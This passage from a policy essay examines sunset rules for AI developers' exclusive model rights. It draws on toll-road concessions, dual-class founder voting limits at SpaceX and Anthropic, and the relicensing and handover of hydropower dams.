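4. The company's right to collect tolls ends when it has received that sum.

In 1998, Chile used a limit by amount earned for the highway from Santiago to Valparaíso and Viña del Mar. The company's right ends sooner if traffic is heavy and later if it is light. If the state wants the road back early, both sides can use the revenue the company has yet to collect under the limit as a starting point for a fair price.

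The same rule could apply to an AI developer. Suppose a developer may keep its exclusive right until it has earned $100 billion in today's money, at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and that its profit starts at $10 billion a year. The table compares this rule with a fixed term of ten years.

| Yearly growth in profit | When the right ends under the amount rule | What a fixed ten years would bring, in today's money |
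|---|---|---|
| 40% | After 4.6 years | $636 billion |
| 10% | After 10 years | $100 billion |
| 5% | After 13.9 years | $79 billion |
| None | Never | $63 billion |

If the legislature expected profits to grow by 10 per cent a year, the two rules would look identical when it passed the law. If profits then grew by 40 per cent a year, a fixed term would give the developer more than six times what it needed, while the amount rule would end its right in less than half the time. If they grew by only 5 per cent a year, the amount rule would give the developer almost four extra years to recover its money.

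The fast-growing developer would also have the strongest reason to cheat. After 4.6 years it would be earning about $63 billion a year, so delaying the target by a year in its accounts would gain it about $47 billion in today's money, almost half of the original target. Profit is easy to reduce on paper, and a developer can also reduce it honestly by spending everything on the next model. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, so those months would have added nothing to a total based on profit. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic count toll revenue, which is much harder to hide. A legislature that counted an AI developer's revenue would have to set a higher total, because some of that revenue pays for running the model.

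Arditti's proposal to give each project just enough time to be worth starting requires the government to know what the project costs. The auction removes that requirement, because companies that ask for too much lose to lower bidders. But several companies can bid to build the same road, whereas a frontier developer usually decides for itself what to build and has no rival bidding for the same right. A government could hold an auction for a model it commissioned. For other models it would have to estimate the total itself, which again requires knowing the costs.

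An AI system also depends more on its operator's effort than a road does. Traffic between two cities depends mostly on how many people want to travel, so a road company that does little to attract drivers loses few of them. A developer has to keep improving its product, but under the amount rule its total return would be the same however quickly it arrived, so it would have less reason to seek new customers or cut costs. Competition from other developers would weaken this effect but not remove it.

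Earnings are a poor measure of power. A developer that supplied an army cheaply could become indispensable long before it had earned $100 billion. The amount rule works well for investors who ask how long they need to get their money back, but someone worried about the army's dependence on the developer would want a different trigger, or at least an additional one.

### The earlier of a date and an event

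The developer in the bottom row of the table never reaches $100 billion, so the amount rule would leave it with a permanent right. A maximum of 15 years would prevent that by ending the right after the developer had earned about $78 billion in today's money. The investors would bear the rest of the loss, as they do with most products that disappoint.

Contracts in the AI industry already combine dates with events. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Amazon's February 2026 agreement with OpenAI obliges Amazon to invest a further $35 billion if OpenAI moves to sell shares to the public or reaches a milestone redacted in the published filing. GeekWire reports that the commitment expires on 31 December 2028 if neither has happened by then.

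When a right ends on a date or at an event, whichever comes first, the date limits how much anyone can gain by arguing about the event. A dispute in September 2026 over whether Astra was AGI could have affected Microsoft's research rights for a little over four years at most. Investors can plan for the latest possible end but still have to allow for an earlier one, so some will also want a guaranteed minimum term.

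A developer could try to prevent the event that ends its right. In the October agreement, Microsoft's research rights covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use, while its rights to released models and products ran through 2032. OpenAI could therefore have influenced what Microsoft could use in 2031 by keeping its best model in-house. A developer facing a public sunset might do the same. If its right ended when it released a model above a certain level of ability, it could sell a slightly weaker model and use the stronger one to run its own businesses. To prevent this, the sunset would have to count internal use as well as release, and inspectors would need to be able to detect that use.

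If a right ended once earnings reached a set amount, and the law counted each model's earnings separately, a developer could make small changes to a model shortly before it reached the limit, rename it and start again from zero. Counting all the company's AI revenue together would stop this, but it would also shorten the protection for a model that really was new. A reasonable compromise might be to restart the count only for a model that the developer had trained from scratch, although this would give developers a reason to retrain models unnecessarily.

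The simplest way for a developer to defeat an event trigger is to go to court. Suppose the law ends the developer's right in 2036 at the latest, and a regulator finds in 2032 that the event has happened. If the developer keeps its right while it appeals, and the case takes as long as the one over the 2008 hurricane, the right will last until 2036 even if the developer loses.

The law could instead end the right as soon as the regulator made its finding, and compensate the developer if a court later disagreed. That would work for a patent, which a court can restore, but not if ending the right meant publishing the weights. A better rule would require the developer to let its rivals use the model on fair terms during the appeal, while a neutral third party held a copy of the weights and released it only if the developer lost.

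## Time limits on founders' voting control

When a developer's exclusive right to a model ends, the same people still run the company and decide what to do with its next model. At many technology companies, those people are founders whose extra votes keep other shareholders from removing them. A time limit on those votes would therefore restrict the founders' control of the company, which a time limit on patents or weights would not do.

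### How a minority of the shares becomes a majority of the votes

Founders usually keep control through dual-class shares, where one class carries more votes per share than the other but has the same claim on profits. If a founder holds 20 million shares with ten votes each and the public holds 80 million with one vote each, the founder owns a fifth of the shares but casts 200 million of the 280 million votes, or 71 per cent.

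She can then sell most of her stake without losing control. The table assumes that each share she sells becomes an ordinary share with one vote.

| Founder's share of the capital | Founder's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| 40% | 87% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 5% | 34% |

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, while all other shares carry one, keeps a majority of the votes until her stake falls to one-eleventh of the company, about 9.1 per cent. If she holds 10 per cent and makes a mistake that cuts the company's value by $10 billion, she loses $1 billion, the other shareholders lose $9 billion, and she stays in charge.

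These structures have become common. In 2025, 41 per cent of companies that listed in the US had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Why a founder's case for control weakens

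The best-known argument for a time limit comes from the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder may deserve protection at first, but not that she deserves it forever:

1. When a company lists, its founder may understand the business better than any investor, and shareholders who could remove her might force her to drop a good plan too early.
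2. That advantage fades as the market changes, other people learn the business and the founder ages.
3. Meanwhile she often sells shares but keeps her votes, so she bears less and less of the cost of her own mistakes.
4. She has little reason to give up the extra votes voluntarily, even when doing so would make the company more valuable.
5. The extra votes should therefore end after a fixed time, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them.

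The fourth step explains why the decision cannot be left to the founder. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and would be worth $220 billion if every share had one vote. A founder with 10 per cent of the capital would gain $2 billion from the change. If running the company is worth $5 billion to her, in salary, status or the power to pursue her own projects, she will refuse, and the other shareholders will miss out on $18 billion. With a 40 per cent stake, she would gain $8 billion and should agree. So the founders with the smallest stakes, who have the least to lose from bad decisions, are also the least likely to give up control.

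### Sharfman's reply

In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked the two main American stock exchanges to require a stricter version of this limit. Companies would have to end their dual-class shares within seven years of listing unless the minority shareholders voted to keep them for up to seven more. *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures* (Sharfman, 2019) opposed the request.

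He concedes that a leader's special vision may well wear out, and that a founder may hold on to control after it has. But investors know this when they buy the shares, and they can pay less or decline to buy. He argues that if they still accept some companies without a time limit, they probably have a good reason.

Sharfman finds that reason in research by Hendrik Bessembinder, who studied the returns of American public companies from 1926 to 2016. The best 4 per cent of companies accounted for all of the stock market's gain over short-term government debt, and the top 50 accounted for almost 40 per cent of the total. Investors' results therefore depend on owning a few very successful companies, and removing the founder of one of these too soon could cost them more than leaving many mediocre founders in place too long.

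The dispute depends on how likely a mandatory time limit is to prevent a rare, very large success. Suppose 100 companies are worth $10 billion each, and one of them will grow to $500 billion if its founder stays. If the limit made each of the other 99 worth 2 per cent more, investors would gain $19.8 billion. Preventing the one big success would cost them $490 billion, so the limit would be bad for investors if the chance of that were more than about 4 per cent. Sharfman shows convincingly that the loss could be large, but he does not estimate the chance.

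His examples don't settle it either. He points out that four of Bessembinder's top 50 (Alphabet, Facebook, Berkshire Hathaway and Comcast) had dual-class shares with no time limit. That is 8 per cent of the list, compared with dual-class companies' share of about 10 per cent of new listings over the decades Ritter covers. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that dual-class companies are unusually likely to become giants.

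Sharfman also describes Mark Zuckerberg's decision to buy Instagram for about $1 billion in 2012, without telling Facebook's board. Facebook listed a month after the deal, and its shares fell 54 per cent in four months. Shareholders might have punished Zuckerberg if they had been able to outvote him, but by 2019 Instagram was worth an estimated $100 billion or more. This is a good argument for protecting founders in their first years, but a ten-year limit would have left Zuckerberg in control until 2022, long after the purchase had proved successful.

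His objection to the extension vote is harder to answer. Outside shareholders may be unable to judge a founder's long-term plan, which is why she needed protection from them. They would know that ending her extra votes would open the company to takeover bids, which tend to raise the share price, but they could not tell how much the plan they were giving up was worth. The founder might also start managing the company to win the vote as it approached.

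### What the evidence says about time limits

Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared companies that had listed with dual-class shares over the previous 15 years in a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. Nearly half of them gave insiders extra votes forever. Seven or more years after listing, these companies traded at a significant discount to those whose extra votes were set to expire. The few companies that later gave up their extra votes rose in value.

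Jackson's finding fits the prediction that founder control becomes more costly with age. But companies choose whether to have a sunset, and a founder who accepts one may be a better manager or run a business that investors trust more. The evidence that companies rose in value after giving up their extra votes has a similar weakness, because a founder is most likely to agree to the change when she expects a gain.

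*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, matched dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of share. The dual-class companies were worth more at listing, but this premium shrank over the following years. Ritter's data, reported by Lichtenberg, also show an early advantage. Among technology companies that have listed since 1980, those with dual-class shares did about 19 percentage points better than comparable stocks in the three years after listing, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. Investors therefore seem to benefit from founder control at first, and the case for a limit depends on what happens later. According to Sharfman, the law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Solomon dispute the methods of some of the studies that find later harm.

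Few companies have set a date for founders' extra votes to end. Minerva Analytics, a research firm that advises shareholders, counted 259 American companies with dual-class shares in 2025 (Jenkins, *Dual Class*, 2025). Almost four-fifths had a sunset of some kind, but only 24 had one based on time. Six of the 24 met the investors' seven-year standard, and the rest set terms of eight to 50 years.

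Another 120 companies had a sunset based on dilution, which ends the founder's extra votes once her holding falls below a set level. This keeps her from selling her shares while holding on to her power. Minerva rates it among the more effective kinds because it works automatically. But a founder who never sells much can keep control for life, and she knows how much she can sell without losing it.

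All these studies measure what shares are worth to investors. Because they leave out any harm a founder's control does to other people, even a perfect study of this kind could not show how long one person should control a frontier developer.

### Elon Musk's votes in SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, became an AI developer in February 2026 when it took over xAI. On 11 June it priced its shares at $135 each, with trading due to start the next day (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each, while Class B shares have ten votes each.

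Press reports differed on how much voting power this gave Musk. Fortune (2026) described an investor letter that put it at 79 per cent, and investingLive (2026) took 85.1 per cent from the company's first public filing in May. The later prospectus, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), includes the shares being sold and gives about 82.4 per cent, or 82.3 per cent if the banks running the sale took up all the extra shares on offer.

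Musk has a second source of control that doesn't depend on this percentage, because the Class B holders, voting separately, elect a majority of the board. In a letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors (2026) objected that Class B holders would elect 51 per cent of the directors for as long as a single Class B share remained. In an ordinary dual-class company, a founder who sells enough shares eventually loses control of the board, but at SpaceX whoever held most of the last few Class B shares could still choose most of the directors.

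According to Fortune, only the Class B holders can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive or chairman, or from its board. He holds most of those shares, so he can't be removed unless he votes for it. His power over the board depends on his shareholdings and has no end date. Under Bebchuk and Kastiel's proposal, his extra votes would expire in June 2036 or June 2041 unless the other shareholders extended them.

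### Anthropic's seven founders

Anthropic, which began trading on 19 November 2026, took the unusual step of giving its founders control through one share rather than many shares with ten votes each. This Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it. The public's Class A shares divide the other 49.9 per cent, however many there are.

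Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an important limit on the founders' voting power. The general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four. So the founders can defeat any ordinary shareholder proposal and fill three seats, but they cannot choose most of the board by themselves.

The founders' votes also depend very little on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, so the seven together own roughly 10 per cent. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. That would leave the group with about 2 per cent of the company, but Class F would still carry 50.1 per cent of the general vote. If they held ten-vote shares instead, a 2 per cent stake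 would give them only 17 per cent of the vote. Issuing new shares does not dilute Class F's voting power either.

Class F ends once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days, so at least five of the seven have to leave. It has no fixed end date and could last 40 years if three of them stay that long. But because only the original seven count, it should end within their lifetimes, and their children could not inherit control as they might inherit ordinary shares. Jefferson's objection to hereditary offices would therefore apply less to Class F than to a company whose extra votes pass to heirs.

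The founders also lose control of the Class F share's votes on any question where a majority of them can't agree. Those votes then follow the split among Class A holders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). This gives the other shareholders the deciding vote on that question, so the founders have a strong reason to compromise.

Once Class F is gone, ordinary shareholders will control the general vote but will not be able to replace their directors quickly. The board will divide into three groups, each serving three years, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win several yearly elections. The trust will keep its right to elect most directors.

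### The trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to balance its investors' interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes the trustees as a group of experts who would elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Morley, Berger and Simmerman had all advised Anthropic as outside lawyers. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. In late 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

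The trust has no expiry date. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that its trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and that the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. The yearly term is less strict than it sounds, because only the other trustees can refuse a trustee another year.

The trust also does not run Anthropic, and its trustees cannot set the company's strategy or approve a particular model. If they thought Anthropic was about to release something dangerous, they could advise against it and replace the four directors they appoint, but the new directors would then have to act in time.

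People outside Anthropic have argued for years about whether its shareholders could get rid of the trust. The blog AI Lab Watch objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it and that the company had not published the details. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper according to which a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the charter in force before the listing and found no such power. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was private.

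The October filing introduced Class E shares for employees, which carry votes only on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

This makes the trust a weaker check on the founders than its four board seats suggest. The trustees gain nothing from Anthropic's profits, but most employees of a company like this own shares, and their manager may be one of the founders. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the staff revolted. Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). An independent review later attributed the dismissal to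 a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote, so employees who do have one could be decisive.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's share. Its directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, according to KSL. But a duty to balance investors' returns against the good of humanity gives directors wide discretion, and directors chosen by shareholders would probably use it differently.

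When Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, OpenAI was preparing for its own but had not yet filed. No founder holds a majority of OpenAI's votes. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company but appoints and removes all its directors, under a memorandum with California's attorney general. Fortune quotes a critic who expects OpenAI to ask for changes to its agreement with the attorneys general if the structure makes it difficult to sell shares. OpenAI has already abandoned its profit caps, and it may also drop other limits that investors dislike when it next needs their money.

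### The mission as a reason for lasting control

Founder control is usually defended as a way to make shareholders richer, but Anthropic's filing defends it by describing the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company has said that AI could cure cancer or kill everyone. If its safety staff wanted to hold back a new model for six months at a cost of $10 billion, ordinary shareholders might elect directors who would release it. Founders with 50.1 per cent of the general vote can keep such directors out of the three seats they control.

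On this view, the small stake that worries Bebchuk and Kastiel is an advantage. They want the person in charge to own a lot of the company, so that she loses money if she lowers its value. But if the danger is that she will risk other people's lives for money, it is better for her to own little. A founder who has given away 80 per cent of her shares loses much less from a delay, so she may find it easier to be cautious.

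This is a good argument for keeping shareholders from taking full control, but it also counts against letting them decide whether to extend a founder's term. They would mostly ask whether she had made them money. If her control is meant to let her refuse profitable but dangerous projects, shareholders could vote her out for refusing them.

But the argument does not show that the same seven people should keep control until five of them leave. They may have understood the risks of AI better than anyone else when they founded the company, and still be wrong about them in 2046. They may also come to confuse the mission with their own position. Outsiders have no reliable way to tell a founder who stays because she is the best guardian of the mission from one who stays because she enjoys power, since both will say that the mission needs them.

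If Anthropic's trust, which has no financial interest in the company, can be relied on to choose most of the board, it could also decide whether the founders should keep their votes. The Class F share might expire after ten years unless the trust renewed it. This would protect the founders from impatient investors, but they could still lose their votes if trustees who share their aims concluded that the founders were no longer serving those aims.

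The weakness of this solution is that the founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees choose all later ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls choosing five people to make decisions this important "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Renewal by the trust would still be a real test, but it would be a much better one if someone other than the founders and trustees appointed some of the trustees.

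None of this helps Musk's case for permanent control of SpaceX. He elects the company's whole board, so its shareholders have no comparable body to appeal to if he abandons his aims for xAI.

### Who gains the votes that founders lose

When a founder's extra votes end, voting power shifts to the other shareholders. A hospital that relies on Claude to read its scans and a job applicant whom Claude rejects still get no vote on how Anthropic changes the model. The hospital could buy shares to get a vote, but $1 million of them, at the 20 November closing price of $88.91, would be less than a millionth of the company.

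A sunset on dual-class shares only partly answers the argument that control over AI resembles a public office. Under that argument, people must be able to end the power someone holds over them. If Musk's extra votes expired, SpaceX's investors would gain a way to end his control, but people who use xAI's models, or whose governments use them, would still have no way to do so.

Shareholders may also serve the public less well than founders do. Their interest in lower costs and higher sales sometimes leads to better service, but it may lead them to prefer an early release to a safe one. A company with ordinary votes is also easier to buy. If Anthropic lost both its founders' share and its trust, a larger technology company could try to acquire a majority and add Anthropic's models to its own. A time limit meant to break up concentrated power might then concentrate it further, unless competition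 authorities stopped the sale.

Some of the largest shareholders would gain little at first. Amazon and Google owned 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic after the listing, according to Zinner, but their Class N shares have no general vote. The shares become voting shares only if someone unconnected with the company buys them. Anthropic has therefore kept these two suppliers of its computing power from governing it through their shares, though their contracts still give them some influence.

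Sharfman's main argument also fails when we consider people who are not investors. He trusts the bargain between founders and shareholders because both sides know what they are agreeing to, and a buyer who dislikes perpetual control can ask for a lower price. Nobody offers the hospital or the job applicant a lower price for accepting a founder they cannot remove. Even if Anthropic's and SpaceX's investors fully consented to founder control, their consent would not cover anyone else.

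A founder's sunset alone would not give the public any more votes, so a legislature that wanted users or the public to gain some control would have to give it to them directly. It could let hospitals, courts and other large groups of users elect a few directors, or require a public body to appoint some of the members of a trust like Anthropic's. California's attorney general already has a modest role of this kind at OpenAI, where the memorandum lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt the release of a model. These measures would revive Thierer's worry about politicians having power over AI companies.

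## What happens on the expiry date: payment, renewal and handover

When a developer's exclusive right to a model expires, nobody else can run the model until they have the weights, whereas other shareholders gain power the same day a founder's extra votes expire. A legislature therefore has to decide who gets the weights, what to pay the developer, what happens if the date passes without a decision, and how a new operator will learn to run the system. Governments have faced similar problems with dams, mines and satellites.

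### Who receives control

| Recipient | Who can then run the model | Who can stop misuse | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Anyone with enough computing power | Nobody, once copies spread | Criminals and hostile states get a copy |
| Licensed rivals | Each company with a licence | Each company, among its own customers | The government favours friendly companies, or one of them leaks the weights |
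| A public body | One government or agency | The same body | A government combines the model with its police and army |
| A trustee | Nobody, until the conditions for release hold | The trustee | The trustee acts too slowly, or someone gains control of it |

Publishing the weights changes much more than letting a patent lapse, though that looks like the closest comparison. When a drug patent lapses, a rival still needs a factory, skilled staff and a regulator's approval. Weights are a finished product, so anyone who downloads them needs only computers to use them, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Regulators also can't recall the weights from thousands of private machines the way they can order a harmful drug off the shelves.

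The danger of publishing a model depends partly on its age. At the late-2026 lag of about three months, a ten-year-old model would have been worse than freely available ones for more than nine years, so publishing it would add little risk and little benefit. If the term is only a few months or the lag is wider, the type of harm matters more. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as defenders fix them, but one that can teach a novice to make a pathogen may be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, unless vaccines and other defences improve. A sunset clause should therefore require a safety test before publication and name another recipient in case the model fails it.

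Handing the model to a single government avoids publishing it but may concentrate power further. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that a nationalised American project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. Americans might not control it either. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Bostrom also worries that AI able to automate policing, propaganda and military work could help someone stage a coup. The government can restrain a company that owns the model, and the company can refuse the government, but it loses that power once it hands the model to the state.

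A trustee could guard the weights without being able to use them. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests a method in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). An international project would encrypt its weights and give each founding country a part, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of those countries to agree. MacAskill adds that this may not be technically feasible. It would probably work better for a model in storage than for one in daily use, since the operator's machines need the complete weights to answer customers.

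### What the government pays for a dam

American hydropower licences are a long-running example of temporary private control over something the public depends on. Since 1920, companies have needed a federal licence to build and run a dam for electricity on a navigable river. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission now issues these licences, for at most 50 years. Swiger, Southwick and Mairs (1996), in *Paying for the Change*, list what can happen when one expires:

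1. The federal government can take over the dam and pay the owner.
2. The commission can give the owner a new licence.
3. It can license someone else, who must pay the owner.
4. It can issue a temporary licence for a use other than power, again with payment to the owner.

If the government takes over a dam, the private owner receives its "net investment", which is roughly what it spent on the dam and later improvements, minus depreciation. The U.S. Code's *Right of Government to take over project works* excludes goodwill and expected future profits from this sum and caps it at the property's fair value. The owner can also claim damages if losing the dam makes its other property less valuable. The U.S. Supreme Court has explained that after 20 years of operation, an owner must put earnings above a reasonable return into a reserve, which reduces the price the government would pay.

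Congress had argued about whether to pay the dam's cost or its value. Swiger and colleagues quote a congressman who said in 1914 that nobody could tell what a dam would be worth in 50 years. He thought it unfair for the public either to bear the risk of a fall in value or to take the gain from a rise. The final rule is harder on owners, because the owner bears the loss if the dam becomes worthless, but the government can still buy it for the owner's net investment if it becomes very valuable.

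Suppose the same rule applied to an AI developer that held an exclusive right for ten years and spent $40 billion on training a model and $60 billion on data centres. When the right expires, the model is obsolete and the data centres have lost two-thirds of their value, so the net investment is $20 billion. A buyer who expected the business to earn $20 billion a year forever, and wanted a 10 per cent return, would pay $200 billion. Paying that price would mean buying back the exclusive right that had just expired.

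The formula therefore suits data centres much better than weights. The developer would get almost nothing for an old model, which is reasonable if the term was long enough to repay its investment. If the right ended early because people had come to depend on the model, a payment based on net investment would cover the developer's unrecovered costs, but not the risk it took that the project would fail.

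### When nobody decides

If the commission has not decided a dam's future by the expiry date, it must issue the owner one-year licences on the old terms until it does. Private control therefore continues by default. Congress knew this when it designed the system. O. C. Merrill, who later became the first executive secretary of the federal power commission, testified in 1918 that an owner would get a second licence, then a third, "and so on, indefinitely", unless someone bought the dam.

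Present law also favours the existing owner when a rival applies. The commission must choose the proposal that best serves the public interest, but it may not transfer a dam over insignificant differences between the applications. *Removing Obstacles to Dam Removal in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Regulation* (Smith, Amos and colleagues, 2024) counts 121 projects relicensed and 68 orders ending licences from 2010 to 2022. Owners can also give up licences they no longer want, so the 68 orders are not a count of takeovers.

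The federal government seems to have rarely, if ever, used its takeover right. The commission can recommend a takeover, but Congress has to approve and fund it, according to Swiger and colleagues. Another federal department can ask for one and delay a new licence for up to two years. If Congress has not acted by then, the delay ends. In a Wisconsin case that reached the D.C. Circuit (1975), the Agriculture and Interior departments had apparently recommended a takeover. The commission still claimed the power to issue a new or yearly licence, even though the Lac Courte Oreilles band of Chippewa refused to let the power company keep using its land.

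So a right with an expiry date can last indefinitely if ending it requires money, an act of Congress and a willing successor, while continuing it requires none of these. Madison's objection to automatic expiry, that it might destroy laws people wanted to keep, helps explain why Congress made continuation the default. The 1919 Senate report on the bill said dams had to keep running after 50 years because industries would have grown up around them. A hospital that depends on an AI model is in the same position.

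But an AI law could keep the service running without extending the exclusive right. If the date passed without a decision, the developer would have to keep serving its customers and license the model to qualified rivals at a fair price. The hospital would lose nothing, and the developer would no longer profit from delay. If a developer earning $20 billion a year kept its exclusive right instead, it would have a strong financial incentive to ask the regulator for another study.

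### How the Kerr Dam changed hands

Some handovers do happen. In 1930, a subsidiary of the Montana Power Company began building Kerr Dam on the land of the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes in Montana, with a 50-year licence. When the dam came up for relicensing in 1976, the tribes applied for the licence themselves. After nine years of negotiation, the two sides agreed to share a new 50-year licence. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Montana Tribes Realize Long-Held Vision of Acquiring Kerr Dam* (2015), Brian Lipscomb, who led the tribes' power company, explains that Montana Power would run the dam for the first 30 years and the tribes for the last 20.

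The company's interest changed hands twice before 2015, but each buyer acquired only the remaining years. This is a useful precedent for AI, where a developer might sell a model or merge with a rival shortly before its right expired. If the limit is attached to the right rather than the company, the buyer doesn't get a new term.

The two sides still disagreed about the price, with the tribes arguing for $14.7 million and the owner for nearly $50 million, according to Tulalip News. The Flathead Beacon's *Flathead Tribes to Pay $18.3M for Kerr Dam* (2014) reports that arbitrators set it at nearly $18.3 million, only about a tenth of the way from the tribes' figure to the owner's. In the 1960s, the tribes had already charged that the company was not keeping its reserves as the law required, according to a Bureau of Indian Affairs release. A low reserve makes a dam more expensive to buy, so a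 successor needs access to the accounts from the start.

The arbitrators settled the price 18 months before the handover, and the tribes used the remaining time to prepare. The outgoing owner, NorthWestern, trained the tribes' operators, who ran the dam from January 2015 while NorthWestern still owned it. The tribes took over on 5 September with a staff of 27 and contracts with companies that would trade power with them. They had known since 1985 that they would be the successor. An AI law that set a date but left the choice of successor until later would give nobody a reason to hire and train people in advance.

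### Upkeep in the final years

An owner who is about to leave has less reason to look after the property. Suppose a repair to a dam costs $10 million and saves $2 million a year. An owner with ten years left will probably pay for it, but one with three years left would lose $4 million. Paying the departing owner's net investment partly solves this, because the successor then covers the undepreciated part of an improvement. It does little to encourage inspections, staff training and other routine work, because these usually count as running costs.

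The prospect of renewal also encourages good behaviour. When an owner applies for a new licence, the commission has to consider how well the owner followed the old one and how safely it plans to run the dam. But this gives no incentive to an owner who wants to give up its licence. In California, the utility PG&E is trying to surrender its licence for the Potter Valley Project because the old dams cost too much to maintain, according to *Trump allies hit setback in fight to save California’s Potter Valley dams* (von Kaenel, 2026). Farmers who rely on the water want the dams to stay. In November a congressman proposed letting the federal government buy the project (Coryell, *Outgoing congressman files bill to let federal government buy the Potter Valley*, 2026).

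Smith and colleagues report that the commission has identified more than 80 projects that no longer operate. They argue that the commission's handling of violations encourages owners to abandon obsolete dams, and that owners can avoid liability by transferring their licences. They recommend requiring owners to show, when they get a licence, that they will be able to pay to close the dam eventually. This is good evidence that owners abandon dams that lose money, but weaker evidence that they let profitable ones decay before a handover, since many of these owners had no successor waiting.

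Neglect could be worse in AI because a developer needs its best engineers for the next model. Security is a particular worry because the developer has less and less reason to pay for guarding the weights as the expiry date approaches, although the need to guard them does not fall at the same rate. If thieves steal the weights six months before the developer has to share them with rivals, the developer loses only six months of exclusivity, but the public faces the same danger as if the theft had happened on the first day.

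A law could require the developer to deposit money at the start of the term and get it back only after inspectors had checked the model's security and records. A dam's owner must say at least five years before its licence expires whether it wants a new one, and must make its maps, drawings and technical data available to the public. A developer should not publish its security plans, but it could give inspectors the results of safety tests and the tools it uses to detect misuse. Without those results and tools, the successor might receive a working model and learn of its faults only after they had harmed people.

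### The investor's fear of a changed bargain

Investors worry less about a date they agreed to than about a government that changes the terms later. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described this problem for companies that invest abroad and called it the obsolescing bargain. Before a company builds a mine, it can take its money elsewhere, so the host country offers generous terms. Once the mine exists, the company can't move it, and the host is tempted to demand more.

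Suppose the mine costs $1 billion to build and $50 million a year to run, and sells $250 million of copper a year. The government promised to take $50 million a year in tax. Once the mine is built, the government could take $190 million a year instead, and the company would still keep the mine open because it would earn $10 million a year. But the company would never recover its $1 billion, and a company that foresaw this would not have built the mine.

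Even a modest risk of seizure can discourage a long project. The developer in the earlier example spent $100 billion to earn $20 billion a year, and needed 6.9 years to repay investors who wanted a 10 per cent return. If the investors also feared a 5 per cent chance each year of losing everything without compensation, it would need 9.2 years. At a 10 per cent chance, even a permanent right would only just repay them. A government that wants short terms therefore has a strong reason to make its promises believable.

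AI differs from a mine in ways that help the developer. A government that seized the weights would own an ageing model, and the people who could build the next one might resign. Data centres are more like mines, because their owner can't easily move them. Power may also shift towards the developer over time, the opposite of what Vernon described. A country's hospitals and army can usually function without the company that runs its copper mine, but they may come to depend on an AI developer, which could then demand new terms.

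### Bostrom's promise not to expropriate

Bostrom's open global investment model is meant to reassure investors. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. The government could still regulate the companies, block dangerous products and even halt development until the companies met safety standards.

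Bostrom suggests ways to make this promise harder to break. Governments could put it into treaties, and the company could keep some of its weights and data centres abroad. Foreign countries could hold digital keys that keep the American data centres running, and the machines would stop if enough countries withheld their keys. Influential people in many countries would own shares and so would oppose a seizure.

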